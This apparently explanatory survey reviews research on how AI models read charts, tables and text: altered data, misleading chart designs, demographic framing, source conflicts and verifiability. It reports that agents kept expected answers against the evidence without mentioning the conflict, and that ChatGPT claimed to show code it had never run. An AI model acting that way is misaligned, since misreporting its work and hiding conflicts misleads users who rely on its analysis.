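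The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence supported a different answer, they followed it in only 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. In one run, an agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

For ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give, while accuracy with the original data hardly changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They had been able to do the analysis with the real names too, but many had not accepted its result because the names were familiar.

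It is unclear whether plots or tables make a model more likely to fall back on its expectations, because no one has published a test that gives the same model the same altered data in both formats. Wang and Liu used only tables, while bluffbench and Lee and colleagues used only plots, and the models, questions and kinds of alteration all differed. The results from football tables suggest that the number of steps between the evidence and the answer matters. Describing a trend means combining many points, so describing a plot of diamonds may be more like answering a question that links several tables than like reading a single cell.

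A matched test would present the altered diamonds data as a table and as a plot, each with the real names and with neutral ones. The neutral versions would show how well the model reads each format. If the real names lowered accuracy by 40 points with the plot and 10 with the table, the expectation would have done more harm with the plot, even if the model was already worse at reading plots.

### When doubting the data is reasonable

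A person who knows diamonds should distrust a plot that shows large diamonds costing less than small ones. Suppose one dataset in 100 contains an error that reverses a trend, and the chance that large diamonds really cost less is one in 10,000. An error is then about 100 times as likely as a real reversal to explain the plot, so it is sensible to keep believing that large diamonds cost more.

That reasoning justifies a conclusion about diamonds but not the claim that the plot slopes upward, because both explanations start from a downward slope. Reporting the expected slope also hides the one sign that something is wrong with the data.

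A reader that often misreads plots has more reason to rely on what it expects. If 99% of diamond plots slope upward and a reader gets the direction wrong 8% of the time, then a plot that seems to slope downward has about a 90% chance of actually sloping upward. Claude Opus 4.5 did misread 8% of the neutral plots, but those included curves and other patterns, so it probably misjudges a plain trend less often. Even a reader with an 8% error rate should say that the slope appeared to go down and then calculate the correlation, instead of confidently reporting a rise.

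The defence is stronger for some of these tests than for others. "Which planet has the larger diameter?" is literally a question about planets, and "Jupiter" is the true answer whatever the chart shows. A model that must answer with a single letter also cannot add that the chart shows otherwise. The defence does not apply to Bluffbench, where the questions are about what the plot shows and the model can answer at length, or to the football questions, where the instructions made the tables the only source.

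A model that has good reason to doubt the data should say so in its answer. In Zhang and Li's experiment, most runs that kept the old answer despite reversed evidence never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically plausible, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells, the agents followed it in only 67% of runs.

An answer can report the observation and the doubt separately. For the altered diamond data, it might read: "In this plot, price falls as carat rises. That is the opposite of the usual pattern, so a column may be reversed or mislabelled. I would check the raw rows before drawing any conclusion about diamond prices." The user learns what the plot shows and why it may be wrong, and can decide whether to trust it.

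Asking a model for its answer and, separately, whether the data support it may bring out doubts that the model would otherwise leave unstated. Zhang and Li's agents had to record both. They reported full support from the data in 84% of the runs where they followed the reversed evidence, but in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer.

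## Misleading charts and sources that disagree

A model can misread a chart because of what it expects to see. The chart's design can also mislead it about the data, even when every point and bar is in the right place on its axis.

### Correct data in a misleading design

Suppose a bar chart compares the values 50 and 52, and its vertical axis starts at 49 instead of 0. The bars are then 1 and 3 units tall, so the second bar is three times as tall as the first even though its value is only 4% larger. If the axis started at 40, the bars would be 10 and 12 units tall, and the second would be 20% taller. Nothing on either chart is false, and a reader can work out both values from the axis labels, but a reader who only compares the bars will overestimate the difference.

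Inverting the axis, so that zero is at the top, misleads readers more because it reverses the apparent trend. On such a plot, system A's jump from 2 errors to 11 would look like a sudden improvement. Other designs distort proportions. If a bubble's radius is proportional to its value, doubling the value quadruples the bubble's area. A tilted three-dimensional pie chart makes the slices at the front look bigger than equal slices at the back.

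These designs mislead people as well as models. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) cites two tests of people reading charts. Their average accuracy fell from 80% on honest charts to 39% on misleading ones in the first test, and from 89% to 49% in the second. Across 19 models from 2023 and 2024, accuracy on the same tests fell from 52% to 24% and from 48% to 22%.

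However, people and models have trouble with different designs. When a chart misused area, people answered 91.5% of questions correctly and the models 7.4%. When a chart had two different vertical axes, people scored 16.1% and the models 35.5%. An analyst who reads a chart correctly therefore cannot assume that a model will too.

### How far misleading designs move a model's answers

To isolate the effect of design, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (*The Perils of Chart Deception*, 2025) charted the same data twice, once honestly and once misleadingly. They made 100 pairs for each of eight misleading designs and showed them to ten models. For both charts in a pair, the models used a seven-point scale to answer the same question, such as how large the difference between two bars was. The prompts gave no hint that a chart might mislead.

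| Misleading design | Models affected, out of 10 | GPT-4o, z | Gemini 2.5 Pro, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 10 | −7.78 | −2.80 |
| Stretched or flattened line chart | 9 | −3.25 | −2.97 |
| Line drawn through separate categories | 8 | −8.14 | −1.50 |
| Axis that does not start at zero | 7 | −7.61 | −5.60 |
| Bubbles scaled by radius | 6 | −2.27 | −0.15 |
| Two vertical axes | 5 | −3.10 | −1.53 |
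| Three-dimensional pie chart | 3 | −0.80 | −0.83 |
| Bars used for continuous data | 3 | −1.26 | −0.18 |

The z values come from a statistical test of whether a model's ratings shifted consistently between the two versions. A value below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. But z does not measure how many points the ratings moved, and a small shift can produce a large value if it occurs in nearly every pair.

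Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models were the least affected. Each shifted significantly for three chart designs, while the other seven models each shifted for six. Gemini's explanations mentioned the inverted axis in 79% of cases, while none of the open models mentioned it.

A follow-up, *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026), measures the size of the error. It first computes the right rating from the data. The deception score is then the average of

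|rating of misleading chart − right rating| − |rating of honest chart − right rating|

If the right rating is 3 and a model gives 4 for the honest chart and 6 for the misleading one, the errors are 1 and 3, so the design has added 2 points. Subtracting the honest chart's error matters because models often misread ordinary charts too. These are the scores for four of the ten models:

| Error added, in points | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B |
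|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 2.11 |
| Chart type unsuited to the data | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.80 |
| Size out of proportion to value | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Confusing colours on a map | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Axis that does not start at zero | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Two vertical axes | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Stretched or flattened line chart | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
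| Three-dimensional pie or ring chart | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Inverted axes were by far the most harmful design. They added between 1.97 and 2.61 points of error for eight of the ten models, and much less for the two Gemini models. A model that mistakes a moderate increase (6 on the scale) for a moderate decrease (2) is off by 4 points, so a model that made this mistake on half the charts would be off by 2 points on average. An axis that did not start at zero never added more than 0.66 points. In the 2025 study, this design shifted GPT-4o's ratings very consistently, but probably by a small amount.

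Stretched and flattened line charts affected nine models in the first study but only GPT-4o in the second. The models, charts and questions all differed between the studies, so the reason for the different results is unclear.

A low deception score does not prove that a model is hard to mislead, because a model that gave every chart the same rating would score 0. Qwen3-VL-2B scored exactly 0 for both cut axes and double axes, apparently because its answers never differed between the two versions.

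### Remedies and their costs

Tonglet and colleagues compared six remedies on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The most effective was to have the vision-language model write out the chart's data as a table, then have a text-only model answer from the table alone. Accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15.4 to 19.6 points. But two of the models became significantly less accurate on charts that weren't misleading, by up to 8.5 points, because the tables had wrong or missing values.

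Redrawing the chart from the recovered table with a plotting program's default settings helped less but was safer. It significantly improved two of the three models' performance on misleading charts and did not significantly reduce any model's performance on charts that were not misleading.

The other four remedies kept the misleading chart in the prompt and added text, and none had a significant effect. When the models had both the table and the chart, they tended to follow the chart. Reading out the axis labels first did not help, because the models usually copied the labels correctly but still had to combine them with the picture. A warning that described the chart's exact flaw raised accuracy by at most 4.9 points, and users would rarely be able to supply such a warning.

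Mahbub and colleagues had more success with a remedy that keeps the chart. In one call, the model describes the chart as structured text, including the data values, the type of chart and the range and direction of each axis. In another, it answers the question using both the description and the image. The prompt never mentions deception, though the description has an optional field for anything unusual. The average score across all designs fell for eight of the ten models:

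| Error added, in points | Direct answer | Description first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |

This method may have worked better because most of the models were newer, or because the description was more complete than the tables and axis labels that Tonglet and colleagues supplied. It did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's score for inverted axes fell only from 1.97 to 1.35, and Qwen3-VL-32B got worse on cut axes. In some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures, the description correctly reported the inverted axis but the answer did not reflect it, and in others the description contained a wrong value. The score is the difference between two errors, so it would also fall if the extra step made answers about honest charts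 worse. The method needs at least one more model call per chart.

Training can help further. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes with text extracted from the chart. One model call inspects the crops without seeing the question, so that it cannot select evidence to fit a particular answer. With two stages of additional training, this system raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on misleading charts from 45.57% to 74.43%. The gain was 22.95 points after the first stage, which used worked examples. The second stage penalised the model for choosing the answer that the misleading design suggests. The system was also more accurate on ordinary charts than specialised chart-reading models, so guarding against misleading designs did not seem to do harm there.

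An analyst who has the original data can avoid most of this by giving it to the model as a table. A table recovered from the chart is the next best choice if the axes are the problem and someone can check the values. But no table can correct a misleading choice of data. If a chart leaves out the bad years, a table recovered from it will too.

### The same chart with a different group named in the question

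A model's interpretation of a chart can also change when the data and design stay the same. In *Same Chart, Different Story*, Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to interpret 820 real charts and changed only the social group named in the prompt. They had removed any titles that identified a group, so the chart fitted either prompt equally well. In one example, GPT-4o described a fall in youth unemployment as "substantial improvement" when told the chart was about White youth, but described a "lack of meaningful progress" when told it was about Black youth.

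To measure the changes, Rahman and colleagues hid the group names and converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning. They calculated the distance between the two vectors, where 0 means no difference, and treated any distance over 0.10 as a notable shift.

| Average difference between paired responses | Race | Income | Age | Gender | Religion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
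| GPT-5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

For GPT-5, 89.6% of the pairs that differed by race were over the threshold, compared with 8.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

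These numbers probably overstate the effect of the group. The total number of responses suggests that each prompt ran only once, so an average of 0.15 could largely reflect random variation in wording. But that variation should affect all six attributes about equally, so it can't easily explain why Claude's average was 0.02 for race and 0.25 for religion. The measure also doesn't show which group a response favoured.

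In another test, which is easier to interpret, Rahman and colleagues asked the models which of two groups a chart was about and allowed them to decline. The charts contained no evidence about the group, so declining was the right answer, but most models almost never did. Their guesses also followed the direction of the trend. GPT-4o chose White over Black for 85.0% of charts with a favourable trend and 50.3% of those with an unfavourable one. It chose low-income people for 58.7% of favourable charts and 87.0% of unfavourable ones.

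The researchers reduced the differences by hiding the group's name while a model extracted the facts from the chart. The system then wrote a version for each group and revised any differences that the chart did not support. GPT-4o's average for race fell from 0.15 to 0.06. Some of that drop was almost inevitable, because the system compared the two versions and rewrote them to agree. Extracting the facts before naming the group is still a sensible precaution for an analyst who needs only one interpretation.

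### A chart and a report that give different answers

In the studies described so far, the model had one source and could misread it. An auditor may also give a model a chart and a written report that contradict each other. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, built a test of 229 such pairs, called ChartQA-Conflict. In one pair, the chart shows California's 2019 poverty rate as 11.8% and the report puts it at 14.8%. The researchers told the model that the sources conflicted and that neither had priority, and they required a single answer. They put the chart first in some items and the report first in others.

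Ghosh and colleagues then made one source harder to read, in three steps, while leaving the other clean. They blurred the chart and later added noise and reduced its contrast. In the report, they deleted or replaced 8%, 18% and finally 35% of the characters. At each step they measured how strongly six open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, preferred the report's answer:

preference = log p(report's answer) / its number of tokens − log p(chart's answer) / its number of tokens

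Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces the advantage of short answers. The result is positive when the model favours the report and negative when it favours the chart. An increase of 1 multiplies the ratio between the two answers' average probabilities per token by about 2.7.

For each conflict, the researchers calculated how far the model's preference moved towards the chart when the report was hardest to read, then subtracted how far it moved towards the report when the chart was hardest to read. The result is positive if the model shifted more when the report was hard to read, and negative if it shifted more when the chart was.

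| Median difference | Chart against report | Table image against report | Arithmetic: image against text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | −1.22 | −0.97 | +1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.36 | −1.70 | +0.06 |
| Idefics3-8B | −2.18 | −2.00 | +3.88 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −1.16 | −0.90 | +1.95 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −0.28 | −0.39 | +0.62 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | −0.96 | −0.70 | +1.31 |

Degrading the chart shifted all six models more than degrading the text did. This was still true when Ghosh and colleagues replaced the chart with a picture of a table containing the same numbers, so the effect doesn't require bars or lines. In the arithmetic test, the image showed one word problem and the text contained another with a different answer. Degrading the text shifted five of the six models more than degrading the image did, and the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed almost no difference. On another set of arithmetic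 problems, that model shifted more when the image was degraded.

The results are strong evidence against a fixed preference for text or for images in these models. Both tests set an image against text, so a fixed preference should have had the same effect in each. The reversal remained after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy when the model had only the damaged source.

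The cause of the reversal is less clear. The report states its number in text, while the model has to find the chart's number in a picture. The models also started with different preferences in the two tests. When the chart was badly degraded, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's written answers switched to the report on a net 95.7% of the conflicts that could be scored. It must therefore have followed the chart on at least that share when both sources were clear, which left little room for a damaged report to increase it. In the arithmetic test, several models started out favouring the text. Models may shift more when the source they already favoured becomes unreadable.

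GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash also shifted more when the chart was degraded. With slight blurring, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the report in only 3.5% of its scorable answers and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14.4%, but both chose it much more often as the blur got worse. If a model has to choose one source, it is reasonable to rely less on one that is hard to read. But blurring a chart doesn't make its numbers any less correct, and a model with a poor scan should ask for a better copy if it can.

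The effect of source order can also look like a preference for a format, so a fair comparison has to test both orders. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) points out that if a test always uses the same layout, an apparent reliance on text may partly reflect where the text appears. Models given contradictory passages in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tended to favor the first one. Many models also had strong position biases when choosing between contradictory tables in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), although a preference for a particular kind of source could outweigh them.

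### Conflicts between text, tables, infoboxes and knowledge graphs

Models can favor one format over another even when every source is text. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12,000 pairs of contradictory claims, each with supporting evidence. They used GPT-4o-mini to convert some of the evidence into tables, infoboxes or knowledge graphs. An infobox is a short list of facts like the one at the top of many Wikipedia articles. A knowledge graph here is a list of statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "(system A, errors in week 8, 11)". The researchers put the sources in random order and removed questions that a model could already answer correctly.

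The study measured dual coverage, the share of answers that acknowledge both claims, and format preference, the share of one-sided answers that follow a given format, where 50% would mean no preference. When text was paired with a structured format containing the same facts, one-sided answers usually followed the text. On average, the ten models chose the table over the text in 39.8% of these answers, the knowledge graph over the text in 33.6%, and the infobox over the text in 23.5%.

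The order of the other formats is less certain. In a broader test that did not fix the number of facts, the models generally preferred text and knowledge graphs to tables and infoboxes. In the matched test, tables did better against text than knowledge graphs did. The amount of information may explain the difference, because models also preferred structured evidence with more entries. For example, they favoured a table with 12 facts over one with 4, even though extra facts about a subject do not necessarily make the disputed claim more likely to be true.

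Damaged formatting had a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues replaced brackets, colons and separators at random but left the facts intact, the models became less likely to follow the damaged source. A model could therefore follow an incorrect paragraph over a correct table because a file conversion had garbled the table's layout.

In three of the models, the researchers also forced attention to be equal across the two sources. These models then acknowledged both claims more often, but their preferences among formats hardly changed, so equal attention was not enough to make them weigh the sources fairly.

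### How models should report a conflict

When two sources in different formats contradicted each other, the models in *Format as a Prior* acknowledged both claims in only 3% to 24% of answers. They did so more often when both sources had the same format. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were no better at this. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), larger models in a family were generally better at a different skill, finding the right answer despite a conflict.

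The ten models were GPT-4o-mini and open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so current commercial models may report conflicts more often. *Which Source Wins?* does not show whether they do, because its prompt stated that there was a conflict and allowed only one answer. But in the scatterplot experiment described earlier, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned that a plot did not match the data in fewer than 1% of cluster trials.

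*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs models to answer if any document supports an answer, even when sources conflict, and to make the disagreement clear. It also distinguishes outdated information from false information, and lets a model call a claim false only when the evidence itself supports that judgment.

When a chart or table conflicts with another source, a model should first check that both describe the same quantity, period and unit, since many apparent conflicts come from a mismatch in one of these. If the conflict remains, the answer should give both values and their sources. The model can still say which value it finds more credible, but its reason should be about the evidence, such as a more recent date or a closer link to the raw data, and not the format. If a report gave system A's count for week 8 as 4, a useful answer would be: "The chart shows 11 errors for system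 A in week 8, but the report gives 4. System B made 4 errors that week, so the report may have confused the two systems. The original error log should show which count is correct."

Users can make such an answer more likely by asking the model to list any disagreements before it draws a conclusion. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that putting both sources into the same format would also help, if the conversion keeps all the facts.

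## Which formats make a conclusion easier to check

A model's conclusion can be right and still be hard to check. Suppose a model reports that system A made more than five errors in at least one week. If it cites the 11 errors in week 8, anyone with the table can confirm the claim in seconds. If it says only that it analysed the error counts, a checker has to search the table or trust the model. The format that gives the most accurate conclusions may therefore differ from the one that makes mistakes easiest to find.

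### What each format lets a checker do

| The checker receives | The checker can | The checker may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source table and the cells used | look up each value and repeat the comparison | relevant cells that the model did not cite |
| Data file and code | rerun the calculation and change its settings | code that runs but answers a different question |
| Chart and its source data | redraw the chart and compare the two | data that someone left out before drawing it |
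| Chart alone | see the overall shape and estimate values | small differences and wrongly plotted points |
| Summary statistics | test whether the numbers are consistent | outliers, subgroups and the shape of the data |
| Prose | compare it with other evidence, if there is any | whatever the writer omitted |

A checker who has the source table can draw the chart, compute the mean and check the sentence against the table. But none of these formats reveals a mistake in data collection.

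### Linking a claim to table cells

Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Table-Text Alignment*, tested whether models can identify the table cells that decide a claim. Four language-processing researchers marked the smallest set of cells needed to judge each of 372 claims from computer science papers. Models then had to give a verdict on each claim and list the cells by row and column number. The verdict and cell scores below both run from 0 to 100, and the cell score falls when a model misses cells or lists unnecessary ones.

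| Model, reasoning step by step | Verdict | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (100 claims) | 88.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.5 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4 | 22.6 |

GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 88 of its 100 claims but never listed exactly the marked cells. When Ho and colleagues accepted any cell score of 50 or more, it got both the verdict and the cells right on only 30 claims. A second researcher marked the cells for 137 claims, and the two researchers' choices also matched imperfectly, with a score of 78.0.

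Ho and colleagues suggest that the models' verdicts do not come from faithful reasoning. But a model could use the right cell and then miscount its row when citing it, and some claims have more than one valid set of cells. A wrong reference is a problem for anyone checking the conclusion, whatever its cause. If the model had to give the row name, column name and value, such as "week 8, system A, 11", software could confirm that the value is in that cell.

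A few well-chosen cells are often enough to judge a claim. When the researchers gave the models only the marked cells instead of the whole table, three of the four open models improved, including Llama 3.1 70B, whose score rose from 75.2 to 80.1. The fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, fell from 83.5 to 80.6. A second model could therefore check a claim from a short extract if it includes the right cells. If the first model claimed that system A never made more than five errors in a week but cited only weeks 1 to 7, the extract could support the claim even if the system made more than five errors in a later week.

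Highlighting the source cells can also save people time. In *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018), online workers saw a question with up to seven candidate database queries and had to pick the correct one. Explanations with highlighted cells cut the average time for 20 questions by 34% and the median by 20%.

### Code that a checker can rerun

The research company Mathematica tested models on survey data, where a plausible-looking number can easily be wrong. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes 35 tasks using the American Community Survey, some on population estimates and others on cause and effect. The models could write and run Python on the data in one condition and had to answer by reasoning alone in the other.

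Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) found that models with code were 75% to 92% accurate on the population estimates, and that ChatGPT 5.1 got all the cause-and-effect tasks right. Errors without code were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion. But the models without code also had no data, so they could only recall or guess the answers. Mathematica used this condition mainly to test whether the answers were in the models' training data. The comparison does not show how much code helps a model that already has the data in its prompt.

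Code also records how a result was calculated. In a survey like this one, each person has a weight, the number of people in the population that they represent. If one employed person has a weight of 100 and one unemployed person has a weight of 300, the employment rate is 25%, but a model that ignores the weights will report 50%. A reader can't detect this mistake from the sentence "the employment rate is 50%", but can see that the code never uses the column of weights.

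A checker should confirm that the code ran. In Online Journalism Blog's *I tested AI tools on data analysis*, Paul Bradshaw asked four chatbots about companies' gender pay gaps. ChatGPT gave a wrong figure for the share of companies whose gap favoured women and offered to show the "exact code used", although it had not run any.

The four chatbots usually calculated accurately but sometimes calculated the wrong thing. When Bradshaw asked for the biggest pay gap, none named the company where women's mean hourly pay was 549.7% higher than men's. The data recorded gaps in women's favour as negative numbers, so a search for the largest value missed it. Reading that search would show how the chatbot had interpreted "biggest", while rerunning it would only give the same answer. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may ask what the user means. However, *Human-Data Interaction,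 Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) makes the same general point, that code which runs successfully may still combine tables or group records in a way the user did not intend.

Some systems limit the model to steps that a checker can follow. The system in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (2024) answers questions by running a series of database queries and presents those queries as its explanation. The explanation therefore always matches the calculation, though the calculation may be the wrong one for the question.

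### Writing out a chart's data before answering

A model that receives only a chart can still give a checker a table. In *Charts-of-Thought*, Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025) prompt a model to do this in four steps. The model lists the chart's values in a table, sorts the table, corrects any mistakes by comparing it with the chart, and answers using only the corrected table.

They tested the prompt on the 53-question visualization literacy test described earlier, with new data in the charts:

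| Correct answers out of 53 | Ordinary prompt | Charts-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 34.67 | 42.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42.67 | 46.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.33 | 50.33 |

During development, removing the instruction to create a table lowered accuracy by 18%, and adding an instruction to check the table raised it by 14%. Sorting raised accuracy by 11% on comparisons and trends. The models still confused similar colours, misread unusual axes and made arithmetic mistakes.

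In one question, the models had to count the months in which coffee beans were cheaper than in December 2014, and the right answer was 12. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.5 answered 5 and the other two models answered 9. With Charts-of-Thought, GPT-4.5 answered 11 and the others 12. A checker who had only the answer 11 would have to reread the whole chart, but one who also had GPT-4.5's table could tell whether the model had misread a price or missed a month when counting.

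The scores count correct answers, so they do not measure how often the tables were correct. Because the same model extracts the values and checks them, it may misread a bar the same way twice. As with the tables recovered from misleading charts, someone should compare the values with the source data before relying on them.

### How people check an AI's analysis

More material helps people check a conclusion only if they use it. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a software company check an AI assistant's analyses, most of which contained an error. The participants had the code, a written explanation, the original and intermediate tables, and summary charts.

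In 41 of 52 checks, participants began by reading the assistant's explanation or code to see what it had done. After noticing a possible problem, they often turned to the data. In one task, the assistant listed the top-rated Nivea products but left out the brand "Nivea Men". One participant noticed the missing brand in the table, where it was much easier to find than in the code, which searched only for "Nivea".

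Reading the assistant's method first could also mislead people. One participant used the explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched that expectation. Several participants distrusted the summary charts because they could not tell how the software had made them.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten marketing and sales professionals read explanations of eight AI analyses, written in prose alone. They knew that the AI often made mistakes and that the best at finding them would earn a bonus. They found none of the flaws consistently and missed some serious ones entirely. They were more likely to notice faulty logic than something missing, such as the effect of holidays on peak sales.

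In a study by Virk and Liu, the layout of an AI's explanation affected how many people noticed an obvious flaw. The AI had been asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the explanation was in ordinary prose, and eight of nine noticed when it separated the steps. When the explanation also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed, though the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks.

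All ten biologists observed in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) said that an explanation and code would not be enough for them to trust a result they could not see. They were using the AI agent Claude Science on their own tissue images. They consulted an image 101 times, compared with 50 times for the agent's explanation, 33 for plots or tables and 31 for code. A second AI reviewed the work, but the biologists consulted its comments only 18 times, and 13 of those were glances.

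The agent's own pictures were often not enough to check its conclusions. One biologist wanted to compare flagged cells with the original image, but the agent returned fixed plots. It took 24 minutes from the first failed attempt to get a working view in a separate image program. The agent had also used an unsuitable method to find the cells' boundaries, which made some cells appear unusually large. The same biologist saw these cells but missed the mistake, because it seemed plausible that their size was natural for the tissue.

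Both the analysts and the biologists in these studies went back to the source data to settle doubts, which suggests that people need access to it. The studies do not measure how much each format alone helps people find errors, because none of them compared groups who saw the same analysis as a table, a chart or prose. Their participants were also not auditors or safety reviewers.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which format makes a conclusion easier to check. In *Optimizing Data Delivery*, Luera, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked online workers how they would like to receive the answers to 250 questions about data. They chose tables 41.7% of the time, charts about 36% and text 22%. People very familiar with data visualization chose charts 43.2% of the time, compared with 26.4% for those very unfamiliar with it. But the workers saw only the questions and one general example of each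 format, and had no answers to check. A reader who prefers a chart may still need the table to find an error in it.

### The format-swap test

In a format-swap test, an analyst asks a model the same question about the same data in two formats and compares the answers. A mismatch can flag a doubtful conclusion even when nobody knows the correct answer. Agreement is weaker evidence for a conclusion if the model makes the same mistakes in both formats.

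Suppose a model judges claims true or false, and is right 86% of the time from tables and 70% from charts. If the errors are independent, being wrong from the table makes it no more likely to be wrong from the chart. Then:

- both verdicts are right for 0.86 × 0.70 = 60.2% of claims
- both are wrong for 0.14 × 0.30 = 4.2%
- they agree for 60.2 + 4.2 = 64.4%
- when they agree, they are right 60.2 / 64.4 = 93.5% of the time

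Now suppose the model also misjudges from the chart every claim it misjudges from the table. Both verdicts are wrong for 14% of claims and right for 70%, so they agree for 84%. When they agree, they are right only 70 / 84 = 83.3% of the time. A user who accepted only the agreed verdicts would reject 16% of the answers and get lower accuracy than from the table alone.

Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. If w is the share of claims that the model gets wrong in both formats, then

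agreement = 0.56 + 2w

accuracy when they agree = (0.56 + w) / (0.56 + 2w)

where 0.56 is 1 − 0.14 − 0.30.

| Table errors that are also chart errors | Formats agree (%) | Right when they agree (%) | Table right when they disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 100 | 68.2 |
| 30% (independent) | 64.4 | 93.5 | 72.5 |
| 50% | 70.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| 78% | 77.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| All | 84.0 | 83.3 | 100 |

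With these accuracies, agreement between the table and the chart makes a verdict more reliable only if fewer than about 78% of the table errors are also chart errors. If the formats agree more often while their accuracies stay the same, the verdicts they agree on become less reliable, because some of the extra agreement comes from shared mistakes.

A user who knows the model's accuracy with each format can calculate from the rate of agreement how often it is wrong in both. In *Format Matters*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had accuracies close to those in the example, and its verdicts from tables and coloured bars matched for roughly 67% of claims. At that rate, about 39% of the table errors in the example would also be chart errors, and matching verdicts would be right about 92% of the time. Agreement was therefore probably useful evidence for that model on those claims. To repeat this calculation, a user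 needs some similar questions with known answers.

### When agreement is evidence

The same arithmetic applies when two models judge the same claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the overlap as

w = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the table and chart example, agreement stops being useful when ρ reaches about 0.42.

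Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on false claims and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.25 across pairs of models. With that correlation, when the two verdicts in the example agree, they would be right 88.7% of the time, less than three points better than the table alone. One model's errors on two formats could be more correlated than the errors of two models, because its knowledge is the same each time, or less correlated, because it misreads tables and charts in different ways.

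They also found that a tester can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "A made more errors than B in week 8" and "A did not make more errors than B in week 8". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If it accepts both from the table and both from the chart, it has made the same mistake in both formats. Suppose that in 10 of 100 such pairs, a model accepts the false claim from both formats, and in six of those 10 it also accepts the true claim from both. The test detects those six. It misses the other four, in which the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one in both formats, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

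Asking a model the same question again in the same format is often a weak check, because the model can repeat a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from older OpenAI models that were asked each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A test that swaps formats still needs repeated runs in the same format to measure how often answers change by chance.

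Extra answer options do not necessarily make agreement between models a reliable check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so they may be less independent checks on each other.

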